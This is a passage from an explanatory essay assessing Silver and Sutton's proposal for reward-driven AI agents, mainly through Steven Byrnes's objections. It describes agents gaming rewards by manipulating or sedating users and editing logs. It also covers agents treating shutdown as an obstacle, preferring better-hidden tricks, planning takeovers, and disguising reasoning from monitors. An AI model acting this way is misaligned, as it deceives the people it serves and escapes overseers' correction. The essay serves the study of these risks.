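This is close to Byrnes's central objection. He imagines a network with a hundred adjustable weights and argues that if every setting leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing between settings doesn't help. He grants that the paper's description is vague and that he may have misread it. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that one could also treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall goal, with the grounded signals as a means to it. Byrnes replies that such an agent could get more positive feedback by forcing the user to give it or by altering the user.

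He has not proved that every combination is dangerous. He offers examples and challenges others to write down a reward function that he can't find a way to game. But the general problem is hard to avoid, because whatever the weights are, the agent's reward is a number that instruments and software produce.

The new proposal differs from Hibbard's mostly in its range of signals and in letting each user set the goal. Hibbard wanted one recogniser of human happiness for everybody, though his 2004 design already had two layers. Some grounded signals, such as the strength of a new material, don't depend on people, so an agent could not raise them by manipulating anyone's face, though it could still tamper with the measuring equipment. But if the reward includes satisfaction, comfort or health, the error that Hibbard admitted in 2012 returns, because an agent can make people easier to satisfy.

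### Would people's distress stop it in time?

Silver has applied the scheme to the example of a machine that turns the world into paperclips. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025), he imagined a system whose overall goal was to support human well-being and which understood people's signals of distress and happiness. If it made so many paperclips that people became distressed, it would switch to a different combination of signals. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers, and that making this safe would require an enormous amount of research.

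Silver and Sutton compare the process to how people set goals for one another and change them when someone exploits them. They say the process does not guarantee perfect alignment. The comparison is reasonable for people of roughly equal power. A manager can change a sales target that employees are exploiting, partly because the employees can't alter the manager's brain.

Silver's remedy would probably work on a machine that made paperclips and ignored people. People would protest, paperclips would count for less in the machine's reward, and it would make fewer. But a machine rewarded when distress signals fall can also earn that reward by stopping people from sending them. Understanding what the signals mean won't prevent this, because it won't make the machine care about the people who send them.

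Correction also gets harder when the agent can see it coming. Programmers already fix reinforcement learning agents by trial and error. For example, when an agent in a boat-racing game racked up points by spinning in circles, a programmer could fix this by rewarding it for passing markers along the course. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working for some time and then fail badly. An agent that plans well enough will treat a programmer who may switch it off as an obstacle and prepare accordingly, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.

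Silver and Sutton suggest giving an agent a model of the world that predicts its reward, its user's heart rate and its future conversations with the user. Such an agent could foresee a complaint before doing anything to cause one, which would help it prepare.

Suppose one trick adds 0.13 to the reward at every step, but people have a 10% chance per step of noticing and stopping it. Another adds only 0.10, but people have a 0.1% chance per step of noticing and stopping it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first trick is worth about 1.2 in total and the second about 9.1. A planning agent would choose the better-hidden trick even if no one had taught it to hide.

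Since 2025, dishonesty in AI models has proved harder to correct than Byrnes predicted. In reply to a comment on his essay, he called o3's dishonesty a minor training fault that companies would correct very soon without any new ideas. Models from several companies were still cheating on tests in 2026, although GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor on at least one of them. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, gave a series of public lectures that year. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, models that are penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and none of the available fixes is reliable yet.

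Sutton questioned this worry in a talk that Byrnes quotes. He said that these AIs don't exist yet, and asked whether the threat is really a property of them or something that people project onto an unfamiliar "other". Byrnes answers that Sutton is willing to predict what future AIs will be able to do by reasoning about their algorithms, and could predict what they would want in the same way. Sutton's question is fair to ask of anyone who simply assumes that a strange mind must be hostile, but it has less force against an argument about which plans earn the most reward. Sutton later replied to Byrnes on X, in April 2025, and Byrnes responded there.

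### The best case for the proposal

Designers could make better use of many signals by setting the reward to the lowest of the three fitness scores instead of their average. Faking the step count alone would then gain the assistant nothing, so it would have to fake all three scores. Suppose each attempt has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, and any failure ends the assistant's reward for good. It would succeed at all three only 51% of the time, which is too low to justify giving up honest work that yields a reward of 0.6. With twenty signals, it would succeed only about 54% of the time even with a 97% chance on each.

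Attempts to fake the different signals might not be independent, which would weaken this defence. For example, one drug can change a person's heart rate, sleep and mood together. All the signals also pass through a network that outputs a single number, so an agent that can edit that number doesn't have to fake any of them.

Limiting an agent's powers would also help. An assistant that can only send its user messages can't spike the tea or edit the log, though it can still flatter and mislead. Silver and Sutton also expect the physical world to slow things down, since trials of a new drug take time however clever its designer is. But that would slow an agent's research much more than its tampering, because changing a log takes a fraction of a second. Silver and Sutton also want agents to run code and act on their own for long periods, which they admit will give people fewer chances to intervene.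 Byrnes objects that relying on restraints means competing with agents that keep getting more capable and inventive.

Another option is to shorten the horizon, since an assistant that optimized only its user's fitness over the next hour would have little reason to plan a takeover. But Silver and Sutton want assistants that pursue goals for months or years. An assistant that planned six months ahead and acted once a minute would count reward over about 260,000 steps, so it could spend days gaining control of its reward signal and still end up with far more reward.

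The proposal can also be combined with some of the designs already described. If the assistant judged its plans by today's weights and ignored possible changes to them, it would gain nothing by steering its user's satisfaction reports towards steps. That would remove one of the incentives that the upper level creates, but the assistant would still have an incentive to use sedatives.

### What has Silver's company said?

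Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build what he calls an "endlessly learning superintelligence" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest ever first round of venture funding. Junhyuk Oh, who joined to run reinforcement learning, had previously used AI to discover new learning algorithms.

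In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for Sequoia, one of the company's investors, Huang and Lin say the system will learn from the consequences of its own actions in a world built to teach it, without pretraining on human writing or imitating people. *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), from Lightspeed, another investor, adds that the system will act in "engineering environments" and learn from the signals they return.

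On safety, the investors mostly vouch for Silver. Lightspeed praises him for thinking carefully about what it means to release such systems. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* reports that the firm "pushed hard on governance" and was satisfied with his answers, but doesn't say what they were. It also quotes him saying that the company should represent the best of humanity. The British government also invested, and its fund's announcement (Sovereign AI, 2026) mentions no safety conditions. None of the four announcements describes a reward function, so they don't show whether the company will use the two-level scheme.

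Training in an artificial world could be safer for a while, because an agent that knew nothing beyond its simulation might ignore the signal hypothesis, like Michael Cohen's chess program. But Sequoia hopes the system will design materials and medicines, and someone will eventually have to test those in the real world.

Leaving out human writing also has a drawback. Language models learn what people mean by happiness from that writing, but a system that started with no human data would have to learn the concept from its rewards, as Hibbard's machines would have. Human writing is also why Byrnes takes a language model's kindness more or less at face value, with some caveats. He would not trust an agent that learned everything from reward in the same way.

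### Can anyone write a better reward function?

Byrnes has stood by this distinction. In *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he discussed why he expects the kind of AI that he thinks will follow language models to behave ruthlessly, even though today's agents seem friendly.

Byrnes doesn't think the problem is insoluble, because people also learn from reward and many of them are kind. The brain's reward function must contain something that makes us care about other people's welfare. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) reports that he has some hypotheses about how this happens after years of work, but that they need much more experimental data. He sees no good solution for AI yet, and he thinks researchers have too narrow an idea of what a reward function can look like.

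A reader of his companion post, *Reward Function Design*, claimed to have a satisfactory answer, which was to make the AI averse to risk. In the standard version of the formula the reader had in mind, an agent with a total reward of w values it at

1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α means more caution. Suppose honest work would bring a total of 60 and a successful takeover 100, while a failed one would bring nothing. With α = 0.05, the agent should attempt the takeover only if its chance of success is above about 96%, compared with 60% if it were indifferent to risk. That is a real improvement, but like the square-root rule considered earlier, it would not restrain an agent that was almost certain to succeed. The formula also takes the total reward as given, and does nothing to make that total a better measure of what people want.

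The reward functions in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* respond to what an agent does and what happens as a result. Byrnes suspects that the brain's reward also depends on what a person is thinking, which would explain why somebody can feel guilty about a theft that nobody noticed. A fitness assistant built this way might lose reward for merely considering the sedatives, whether or not its user found out. Its designers would need a probe that could recognise such a thought inside a neural network. They would also have to train the assistant without teaching it to think about sedatives in a form that the probe missed. Language models can similarly learn to disguise their written reasoning when their reward depends on a monitor that reads it.
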